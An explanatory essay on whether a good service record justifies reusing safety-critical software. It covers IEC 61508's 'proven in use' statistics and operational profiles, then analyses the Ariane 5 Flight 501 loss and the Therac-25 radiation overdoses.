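# When a service record does not carry over: reused software in Ariane 5 and Therac-25

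## What does a good service record prove about reused software?

In 1996, guidance software reused from the Ariane 4 rocket shut down during the first flight of Ariane 5, and the rocket was destroyed. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), overdosed patients, partly because of a software fault that had hurt no one on the older Therac-20.

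Engineers often infer that software is safe to reuse because it has worked for years, and both accidents bear on that inference. The evidence for it is a *service record* (or service history), which is a record of the software's operation in known conditions, including any failures. Some safety standards allow a formal version of the inference, called *proven in use*, a claim that an element of a system is safe enough because of its documented service record. One such standard is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions. According to IEC (2010), the first edition of its software part dates from 1998, after both accidents, so neither project made a formal claim under it. The standard's conditions, and the arguments over them, still show how much engineers take for granted when they make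 the inference informally.

People have practical reasons for making the claim. A new program has no history, and every change to an old one can introduce a fault. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, imagines a supplier whose sensor software has run for years in many plants and who does not want to change it because it works. Buyers have reasons too. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a short guide from an industry group, mentions plant owners who need safety data on instruments they already run, and designers who cannot find an assessed device on the market. A long record is evidence, but what it shows depends on how software fails.

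### Random and systematic failure

Relays wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the failure rate of one thousand relays gives a fair estimate for the next thousand. Engineers call this *random* failure, which *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) describes as having predictable rates but unpredictable times. A *systematic* failure comes from a design fault and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Software fails only in this second way because it does not wear out, and a copy that has run for ten years has the same faults it had on its first day.

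Reeve concludes that nobody can quantify systematic failures. The main route to compliance with IEC 61508 therefore depends on how developers specify, build, test and document an element. Elements with a long enough history can instead use Route 2S, called "proven in use".

A count of hours in service can be evidence of a program's reliability even if the program always fails on certain inputs and never on others. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, trace the randomness in its failures to the inputs. Which input arrives next is not fixed, so failures come at irregular times even though each has a fully determined cause. A statistician can treat them much like the clicks of a Geiger counter, provided that the program carries nothing over from one run to the next and that the mix of inputs stays the same.

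### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose, then, that failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through t hours without one is

exp(−λt).

Now take a record of t hours with no failures and ask how high λ could still be. A high rate would make such a record unlikely. To be 95% confident, discard every rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. Those are the rates for which exp(−λt) < 0.05, or λ > −ln(0.05)/t, and since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, what survives is

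λ < 3/t (approximately).

For 99% confidence the cut-off is 0.01, −ln(0.01) is 4.605, and the bound becomes 4.6/t. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 100,000 hours, a supplier therefore needs 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%. (Ladkin's essay attaches 90% and 95% to these two figures; Ladkin, in the mailing-list thread *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), accepted the correction a few weeks later.)

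For a safety function in continuous operation, the loosest limit in IEC 61508 is one failure in 100,000 hours. This limit applies to safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), and each higher level is ten times stricter than the one below it.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Clean hours for 95% | Clean hours for 99% | One unit alone, for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
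| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |

These are the lenient figures. An annex to the standard sets the figure at 30 million hours for SIL 2, because it starts from the strict end of the band. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests this may be because a single element should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function.

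Suppliers shorten the wait by pooling hours from many units, so a hundred sensors can collect 300,000 hours in about four months. They count those hours as equivalent to 34 years on one sensor, but they may not be equivalent. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them will run for two hours.

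They also argue, more broadly, that it is unwarranted to assume a constant failure rate for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. Pooling the hours of many copies does not help. A hundred copies started on the same day would have gathered 3.5 million hours, enough on paper for SIL 2, but all of them would have failed on 29 February.

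Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that such examples break the constraints of the model and so cannot count against it. This is mathematically right, because the date is an input to the program and the four recorded years did not include 29 February. But the reply is less useful to engineers, since anyone who had known that the date mattered would have tested 29 February. The hours in the log cannot establish that the conditions for the bound are met.

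### The operational profile

The condition that matters most for reuse concerns the *operational profile*: the set of inputs and conditions that software meets in use, with how often each occurs. Sort the inputs into classes. Let p₁ be the share of runs that fall in the first class and f₁ the fraction of those runs on which the software fails, and so on for the others. The probability of failure on a run is then

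P = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

If the classes are narrow enough, the f's depend only on the software, while the p's depend on where it runs. A service record measures only the total, P, where the software ran before.

Suppose a pump controller fails every time the pump starts against high pressure and works perfectly otherwise. At the old plant, a high-pressure start happens once in 100,000 runs, so P is 0.00001. The owner logs 10,000 runs and has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If the log is clean, the owner can state, at 95% confidence, that the controller fails on fewer than 3 runs in 10,000. That statement is true, because the actual failure rate at the old plant is one-thirtieth of that limit.

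A second plant buys the controller, with its code unchanged. Every start there is a high-pressure start, so P goes from 0.00001 to 1 and the controller fails on its first run.

On average, the old log would contain only 0.1 high-pressure starts, too few to limit how often the controller might fail on them. For a class that makes up a share p of n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability f is 3/(np). Here that bound is 30, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. To show that the controller fails on fewer than one high-pressure start in a thousand, the old plant would have to log 300 million clean runs. A test rig that produced only high-pressure starts would need 3,000.

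This is why Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the new use must be identical to the old one, not just similar. They give the example of a maintenance mode, which some critical software has. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and while it is on, the software does not do its normal job. The developer's records leave that combination out as irrelevant to ordinary operation. If it occasionally occurs in the new system, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two input distributions match in every other respect. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains more generally that software is full of sharp choice points, so a small change in input can cause a large change in output.

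Some programs can meet the condition. A protection system that activates on demand, reads a few values, acts and then returns to a known starting state has short, separate runs that an engineer can compare. But each run of an operating system, from start-up to shutdown, is one enormous sequence of inputs that will probably never recur. For Ladkin and Littlewood, it "remains a mystery" how anyone could show that the future will match such a run. They also require the log to contain every failure, including those that some other part of the system made harmless.

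### What IEC 61508 asks about the earlier use

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. Its proven-in-use route for software consists of a reference to a clause in Part 2, even though Part 2 excludes software. According to Analog Devices, that clause requires the supplier to analyse the impact of any differences between the old and new operating environments. The 61508 Association says users need, at a minimum, recorded hours in use, firmware revision records, a formal system that separates safe from dangerous failures, and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". It calls the requirements very demanding.

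Ladkin finds the requirements in the 2010 text too weak where they matter. On Ladkin's reading, the text requires the new use to be "sufficiently similar" to the old. The temperature sensor example in the 2013 essay shows how an honest supplier and an honest assessor can both misapply that phrase.

The sensor's software, version 1.4, has run for a year in a hundred installations, for a total of just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. That is enough for SIL 1 even at 99% confidence. A chip maker has discontinued the sensor's peripheral chips, so the supplier fits the compatible successor and carefully checks that it responds to the old instructions as the old chips did. In the existing plants the air is normally at about 100°C. Occasionally something goes wrong and the temperature spikes to 500°C, with caustics in the air. The operators then shut the plant down, inspect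 the sensor and start again. The new customer's plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification allows for that, and the assessor accepts the use as sufficiently similar.

The new chips are more sensitive to the harsh air and raise more error signals, sometimes four at once. The software can handle these signals and logs them, but the third time four arrive together, the log runs out of space and the software stops. This never happened in the old plants, because a shutdown followed every spike and the software started afresh. In the new plant the sensor fails dangerously about once a fortnight, whereas SIL 1 allows one such failure in eleven years.

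The restart was a *hidden dependency*, a condition that safe behaviour relies on but that nobody has recorded with the software. It was a practice at the plants rather than a feature of the sensor. Half a million hours of data from those plants could not reveal the dependency, because the practice was in place throughout.

In July 2013 the German standards committee, on which Ladkin was then working, finished a proposal for stricter conditions, according to Ladkin's message in Loebl (2013), *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*. The IEC's technical specification, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), followed. It requires a supplier to document the combinations of input data, the order in which the software's functions run and the timing between them, and to justify the claim that those combinations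 occurred in the earlier use "with the same relative frequency" as they will in the new one. Hardware and demand profiles must also be identical, and a supplier that meets all these conditions can still claim no more than SIL 2.

The third edition will bring these requirements into the software part of the standard and extend them to the two higher levels, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-3 ED3*. Voting on Part 7 ended on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the edition.

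Ladkin acknowledges that a supplier can lose sales by being strict about service records. In his essay, the supplier repairs the log, verifies the new version thoroughly and collects another half a million failure-free hours in the harsh environment. A customer then asks for SIL 2, which requires two and a half million more hours, so the supplier has to say that the sensor will qualify in a few years. The customer goes to a competitor who logs less but has followed the development steps listed in the standard and can sell immediately.

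An engineer can compare only the conditions that someone thought to write down, so two environments described as identical may still differ. Ladkin and Littlewood tell of a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. The program had no use for location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided library functions that might rely on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

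## Why did software that worked on Ariane 4 shut down on Ariane 5?

The guidance software that Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4 had a hidden dependency. It worked only if the rocket gained horizontal speed slowly during the first 40 seconds of flight, as Ariane 4 always did. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and on its first flight, from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, the software shut down about 30 seconds after lift-off.

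The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an Inquiry Board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Board published its findings six weeks after the accident in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

### The first 39 seconds

On Ariane 5, an *inertial reference system* (SRI, its French abbreviation) used laser gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The SRI sent these measurements to the main on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. A second SRI with identical hardware and software ran alongside the active one as a backup. The SRIs' design, and the software in particular, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

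Before launch, an SRI determines which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation while the rocket stands still. This alignment function has no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running. The SRIs entered flight mode three seconds before H0, the command to ignite the main engine, and alignment was set to continue for 50 seconds from then. Lift-off came about seven seconds after H0, so alignment was due to run for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

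The alignment calculation assumes the rocket is stationary, so it treats real movement as sensor error. One of its results, the *horizontal bias* (BH), indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the SRI senses. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

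At 36.7 seconds after H0, BH in the backup unit was too large to fit. The conversion raised an *exception*, a signal that the processor could not complete an operation. No code handled the exception locally, and the processor shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. Had BH stayed in range for another ten seconds, the alignment function would have ended on schedule.

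As it failed, the active SRI sent a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and commanded a large correction for an attitude change that had not happened. The booster nozzles swung to their limits, followed by the main engine's nozzle. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air separated the boosters from the main stage. This separation triggered the self-destruct system about 39 seconds after H0 and about 4 kilometres up.

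Searchers recovered both SRIs from the mangrove swamp and savanna east of the pad. The active unit's memory was especially useful because the rocket could transmit failure details only from the first unit to fail, which was the backup. Investigators also ran the SRI software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. The sequence of events is therefore well established, but it is harder to explain why so many reasonable people let it happen.

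### A function that Ariane 5 did not need

The alignment function kept running after lift-off because of a problem with countdowns on earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition. Five seconds before ignition, the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, they could in principle try again quickly, but a normal realignment took 45 minutes or more, so they might miss a short launch window. More than ten years before flight 501, the programme therefore required alignment to continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. Controllers used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

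Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and no such requirement, but the project kept the function for "commonality". Lions presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4 unless the change was proven necessary.

This is the informal argument from a service record, but Ariane 4's early trajectory kept BH below the limit with an adequate margin. Its operational profile included no flights on which BH overflowed, so no number of successful launches could have tested what the software did when that happened.

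### Three variables without protection

The developers knew that conversions could overflow. They analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three, including BH, unprotected. Protection takes processor time, and the SRI's computer had a maximum workload target of 80%.

The developers reasoned that the three remaining variables either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. This was wrong for BH on Ariane 5, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The project partners made the decision jointly, at several contractual levels, so it was hardly one programmer's oversight. But the reasons were not mentioned in the source code, only in the project's large body of documents, where an outside reviewer was unlikely to find them.

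The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. A supplier working from those documents had no figure for how fast the new rocket would move sideways, so it had no reason to reconsider BH.

### Two identical units

The exception led to the loss of the flight because the system specification required the SRI to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and stopping its processor. An SRI cannot usefully restart in flight, because recalculating the rocket's attitude from scratch is too difficult.

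The rule of shutting down a suspect unit and relying on a healthy one makes sense for random hardware failures. If a random fault stops an SRI on one flight in a thousand, and such faults are independent, both units stop on only one flight in a million. The second unit adds little protection against a systematic failure such as an overflow, because two units that run the same program on nearly the same measurements will overflow at nearly the same moment. The chance of losing both is then close to the chance of losing one.

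Adding more identical units would not have prevented the shutdown. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a report for the French computer science institute INRIA, points out that any number of identical units will fail together once a design fault they share is triggered. Engineers can either prove that there is no such fault or build the units differently from one another, but the Ariane 5 project did neither.

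Lions traces the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures and assuming software is correct until shown to be faulty. The Board preferred to assume software is faulty until shown to be correct. It also noted that the SRIs' computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude. Both units were still healthy when they shut down, and the number that had overflowed belonged to a function with no purpose in flight.

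### How the tests missed it

Engineers qualified the flight control system in stages, from single pieces of equipment up to the complete system. Each stage was supposed to check what the previous stage could not.

The SRI's equipment tests covered environmental conditions rigorously and went beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but none of them put the unit through Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. A test bench cannot reproduce a launcher's accelerations, but engineers could have fed the SRI simulated accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight while a turntable supplied the rotation. According to Lions, that test would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran it, mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory.

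The second opportunity came at the Functional Simulation Facility, where engineers simulated many complete flights in *closed loop*, meaning that the main computer's commands moved a simulated rocket, whose motion then determined the computer's next inputs. These simulations used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the SRIs. Some separate tests connected a real SRI to the main computer, but only to check the wiring and basic communication.

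The original plan had been to include the real SRIs, with electronic signals in place of their gyroscopes and accelerometers. In 1992 the project changed its mind, for four reasons:

- The SRIs should count as fully qualified at equipment level.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
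- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. Checking that the whole system worked together mattered more in this test than precision, and engineers could establish the guidance's precision by analysis. The first argument did the most damage, because the system testers assumed the equipment tests had covered the SRI, but those tests had not included the Ariane 5 flight. The Board saw a "definite risk" in treating the SRI as validated by its own qualification or by previous use on Ariane 4.

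Technical judgement may not fully explain what happened. The rocket was carrying ESA's four Cluster science satellites, whose project manager said, according to Furniss in *Flight International*, that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment. The Board's account of the 1992 decision mentions no such refusal.

### What the Board recommended

The first of the Board's fourteen recommendations was to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software needed in flight. The Board also told the programme never to let a sensor stop sending its best available data, and to run complete closed-loop simulations before every mission, using as much real equipment as possible.

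Other recommendations from the Board dealt with what the engineers had taken for granted. It asked them to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check the range of each variable. It wanted the documents that justified design decisions to get the same attention as the code. It wanted reviews to include outsiders and examine the substance of an argument, rather than confirm that checks had been done. It also wanted clearer lines of authority among the partners.

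ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement issued four days after the report, committed the programme to acting on all fourteen recommendations. De Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5* describes the resulting plan of more than 40 actions. Engineers changed the software so that alignment no longer ran in flight and exceptions would not stop the processor. If the processor stopped anyway, the outputs would freeze at their last valid values. The simulation facility gained connections for a real SRI processor and for a gyroscope platform on a turntable.

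The plan also changed who was responsible for software inside equipment. Previously the programme had managed each piece of equipment as a single item, so its software appeared only in the functional requirements for the hardware, and people elsewhere knew too little about its effects. Now the Industrial Architect, the company responsible for the whole launcher, had to approve the software's specification and check how its use would affect the rest of the system.

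### The dispute over the cause

Computer scientists largely accepted the Board's sequence of events and argued about what kind of mistake it revealed. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, rejected bad management, the programming language, design, coding and testing as explanations. They called the accident a "reuse specification error". They said the requirement that BH fit into 16 bits appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code.

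Their remedy was a *contract*, a statement in the program itself of what a routine requires of its inputs and what it guarantees in return. For the conversion they proposed this precondition, written in Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed:

`horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

They wrote that it would probably have prevented the crash. Processor time was limited, so they did not expect the check to run during flight, but they thought it might have caught the error in testing. Their argument relies mainly on reviewers, who would have compared every use of the routine with its precondition and seen that Ariane 5 violated it.

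The Board's findings support much of this. The SRI's specification did not state the restrictions that resulted from how the unit was built, and Lions says that stating them would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. But Jézéquel and Meyer are too generous about the original decision. They describe the analysis of BH as correct for Ariane 4 and argue that engineers who have proved a condition impossible need not check for it. The Board found no such proof. The conclusion held on Ariane 4 because of how that rocket flew, but according to the Board, nobody had fully worked out what values BH might take if alignment continued after lift-off.

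Drawing on experience with flight control software for military aircraft, Garlington (1997) replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that a contract would have helped only if the developers had thought to include the right condition and had written it correctly. Reviewers with the right expertise would also have needed to read it carefully and have the data to test it. The published precondition shows how easily a condition can be written incorrectly. It takes an integer as its input, but flight 501 failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the exception would have occurred before the check. It also has no lower limit, although a number below −32,768 would overflow too.

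The missing trajectory is a bigger problem for the contract argument than those slips, which are easy to fix. A reviewer who read that BH must not exceed 32,767 would still have needed to know how high it would go on Ariane 5, and the partners had agreed to keep the necessary data out of the specification. Garlington doubts that a reviewer with a long list of conditions to check would have challenged that agreement. Turning the checks on during testing would not have helped either, because no test gave the SRI an Ariane 5 trajectory. If the checks had stayed on in flight, the violated precondition would have raised an exception, which under the existing rule would have stopped the processor anyway.

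Given the Board's findings, Garlington is right that a contract alone was not enough, and that a realistic test could have exposed the fault without one. It is less clear that reviewers would have missed a stated limit, because the company in charge of the whole launcher had the trajectory and its engineers could have compared the two. Garlington allows for this but notes that the same company had taken part in leaving the trajectory out. Nobody can know what its reviewers would have done.

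Jézéquel later answered on a web page that also collects comments from others, including Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language in which the SRI's software was written. Dewar thought that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash, and objected to the suggestion that a particular language would have. Jézéquel replied that the article had never claimed contracts were sufficient or necessary. On this view, engineers need to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This claim is easier to defend than "probably yes", and the Board's findings support it.

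Le Lann attributes the accident to a failure of *system engineering*, the work of turning the needs of a whole system into complete specifications for its parts, and not to any fault in the software. The programmers met the specification they had. How large BH can become depends on how the rocket flies, and programmers cannot know that unless the engineers of the whole launcher tell them. If engineers had built the same conversion as an electronic circuit, with the same 16 bits for the result, flight 501 would have failed in the same way.

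*The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, a later note by Le Lann, attributes the failure to a single omission: nobody specified that alignment should stop at lift-off. Only someone who knew Ariane 5's design could have known that it should. The "Ariane 4.5" of the title is an imaginary rocket that has Ariane 5's technology but still needs alignment in flight. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview on the website of Ladkin's research group, finds the argument compelling.

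Much of Le Lann's argument fits the Board's facts. The supplier followed its specification, and the decisions to omit the trajectory and keep the function belonged to the wider project. The claim of a single cause is weaker, because the unprotected conversion and the shutdown rule were separate decisions, and reversing either could also have kept the guidance working. By the Board's account, Le Lann is also wrong to treat BH as an input to the nozzle commands, since it was an internal measure of alignment. The Board's formal statement of the cause refers to errors in the SRI's software, but its recommendations on trajectory data, whole-system tests and the partners' responsibilities are largely about system engineering.

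Le Lann wrote in a later note that experts had told him they had found non-fatal errors in the software, so Ariane 4 had operated successfully for more than ten years with those errors present. On the next two Ariane 5 flights, 502 and 503, alignment was switched off after lift-off, so neither flight could test whether the conversion had been properly repaired.

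## How did code that hurt no one on the Therac-20 overdose patients on the Therac-25?

Ariane 5 reused software on a flight path it had never been used for. AECL also reused software in the Therac-25, but left out much of the hardware that had kept software failures from harming patients. The fault that caused two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986 was also present in the older Therac-20, where it blew fuses but hurt no one.

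Most of what is publicly known about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). No official body investigated them, so Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. AECL treated its software design as proprietary, and they reconstructed some of their account of the code from AECL's repair documents.

### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

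The Theracs are linear accelerators, which destroy tumours with a beam of high-speed electrons. The electron beam treats shallow tissue. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires the electrons at a target to produce X-rays.

In the early 1970s AECL and a French company, CGR, began building accelerators together. Their Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the later Therac-20 could produce either X-rays or electrons. Both were older CGR machines with a minicomputer added for convenience. Hospitals had already used those older machines without a computer, and the two companies kept the existing hardware *interlocks*, which are devices or checks that prevent a dangerous action unless set conditions are met. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the machine spread its electron beam.

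AECL developed the Therac-25 without CGR and designed it for computer control from the start. The commercial version came out in late 1982, and eleven machines went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL decided not to duplicate all the old hardware protection, because the computer could monitor the machine instead.

Much of the program that did this monitoring was older than the Therac-25. According to the article's sidebar *Therac-25 software development and design*, one programmer developed it over several years from the Therac-6 software, which dated from 1972. The Therac-6 had no electron mode, so AECL's engineers took the electron-mode routines from the Therac-20.

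The new program's most dangerous job was positioning a turntable that carried the equipment for each mode. For electrons, the turntable moved scanning magnets into place to spread a narrow beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, it moved in the target and a cone-shaped filter, which absorbed so much energy that the machine needed about 100 times more beam current than it did for electrons. If the machine fired at X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position, nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

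### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a patient at the East Texas Cancer Center was due to receive 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. They moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other values, and started the beam when the screen showed the machine was ready.

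The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the machine fired again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator did not know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door. The patient died five months later. Simulations later indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, delivered in under a second to an area about a centimetre across.

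The overdose caused the low reading. The beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers that measured the dose, and they registered almost nothing.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital ruled that out and resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54, which depended on how fast the operator typed.

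The cause was a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the relative timing of tasks running at once. One task read the keyboard, another set up the beam and a third moved the turntable. They communicated through shared variables, and Leveson and Turner reconstruct the failure roughly as follows:

1. The operator enters "x". The set-up task loads the X-ray beam settings and starts adjusting several bending magnets one after another, which takes about 8 seconds.
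2. A flag shows that the adjustment is under way. The program looks for edits only while this flag is set, but it clears the flag after the first magnet. It ignores any edit made while it adjusts the others.
3. The operator reaches the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task records that data entry is complete. The operator then goes back up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom, all before the 8 seconds are over.
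4. The turntable task reads the new mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The set-up task finishes with the magnets and finds data entry marked complete. That mark means only that the cursor has been at the bottom at some point. The task moves on without reading the mode again, so the beam keeps its X-ray settings.

The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program apparently never compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. AECL's repair kept the flag set until the last magnet was ready and added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the bottom line.

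A beginner who typed slowly would probably not have triggered the fault. The Tyler operator had become fast through practice, so the operational profile changed as staff gained experience, even though the machine and the code stayed the same. AECL's engineers did not type that fast, and after the second accident one of them again failed to reproduce the error until Hager explained how quickly to make the edit.

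### Blown fuses in Chicago

Therac-20 users heard informally about the Tyler accidents, and some checked their own machines. One was Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, where students trained on a Therac-20. At first Borger could not reproduce the error. It took two months to link it to a problem the centre had had since it acquired the machine.

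Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, shutting the Therac-20 down. This could happen three times a week while the students were learning and then not at all for months. Borger realised that beginners make many kinds of mistakes and correct them in unusual ways. He found by experiment that certain sequences of edits were associated with the blown fuses, and he traced the shutdowns to the same fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, passed the warning to other Therac-20 users in December 1986.

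On the Therac-20, the independent circuits kept the beam off when this happened, so the fault was only a nuisance. Each trip was a *masked failure*, a software failure that another part of the system makes harmless. Anyone reading a maintenance log would have seen an electrical problem that came and went with the school year. Ladkin and Littlewood require a service record to include failures made harmless by other equipment, which is hard to do when the people keeping the log don't know that the software has failed.

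### No injuries and no failures

The Therac-20 had a clean injury record, but that is a record of the software and the protection together. If F is the rate at which the software sets up a dangerous beam, and q is the chance that the protection fails when it does, the rate of harm is

H = F × q.

The Chicago trips give a rough idea of how much q matters. Suppose each trip stood for one dangerous set-up and the circuits failed to stop one in 10,000 (an invented figure), so that q was 1/10,000. At three trips a week, a dangerous beam would then get through about once every 64 years. Without the circuits, q is 1, and the same software would produce three dangerous beams a week.

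The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from an absence of injuries. Suppose hospitals had given 100,000 treatments on Therac-20s and hurt nobody. Using the zero-failure bound, they could be 95% confident that the rate of harm was below 3 in 100,000 treatments. Dividing that rate by q gives the limit on F, which is 0.3 if q is one in 10,000. The record would therefore be consistent with software that set up a dangerous beam in almost three treatments out of ten.

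The Therac-25's program could shut off the high voltage if the beam was excessive, but only after three high readings in a row. This took 0.3 seconds, which was too slow to prevent the overdoses at Tyler.

### How AECL used experience as evidence

In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. AECL assumed that extensive testing, on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units", had reduced programming errors, and its report stated that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis." AECL also assumed, correctly, that software does not wear out, but it considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random interference, so the analysis, as on Ariane, covered random failures but not systematic ones.

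The tree did have boxes for the computer selecting the wrong mode, with a probability of 4 in a billion, and the wrong energy, with a probability of 1 in 100 billion. Leveson (1995) notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the book *Safeware*, that AECL justified neither number. Experience with the machine could not have justified them either. Rose (1994) reports in *Fatal Dose*, a magazine investigation, that the Therac-25 in Marietta, Georgia, had given 20,000 irradiations before the first known overdose, in June 1985. Even 20,000 irradiations without a failure would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 6,700.

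AECL also relied on the absence of reported injuries. In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn, and the hospital asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it. AECL replied on 24 February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have, and that it apparently had no other cases of "similar damage".

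AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury seven months earlier, and the Georgia patient had sued the company in November. Rose suggests that "similar damage" may refer to the stripes, which would make the sentence narrowly true, but the hospital took it as reassurance. Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of the claimed improvement in safety. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, so a hospital could hardly check what it was told. AECL told Rose that Leveson and Turner's article was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for responding quickly, but declined to say which details were wrong.

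At a meeting of Therac-25 users, AECL's quality assurance manager said the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When the users pressed the point, this turned out to mean "2,700 hours of use". If those hours were free of failures and matched hospital conditions, they would support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 900 hours. Eleven machines running 40 hours a week could have about 25 dangerous failures a year at that rate. To support a claim to the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, a supplier would need 111 times as many hours.

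Neither condition looks safe to assume. The users' group first met in August 1986, after five of the six known overdoses. AECL's quality control manager also testified that a "cursor up" problem had appeared at two clinics in 1985, though nobody can tell whether it was related to the Tyler fault. The figure of 2,700 hours also doesn't show how often anyone changed the mode and got back to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds. If nobody did, those hours contain no evidence about the fault.

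AECL prepared a new safety analysis in 1987 and 1988, this time including the software. The article's sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* gives the "generic failure rate" as 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, which AECL justified by the software's historical performance. The figure is plausible as an average. Six overdoses in 60,000 hours would produce that rate, and eleven machines running 40 hours a week would log those hours in just over two and a half years.

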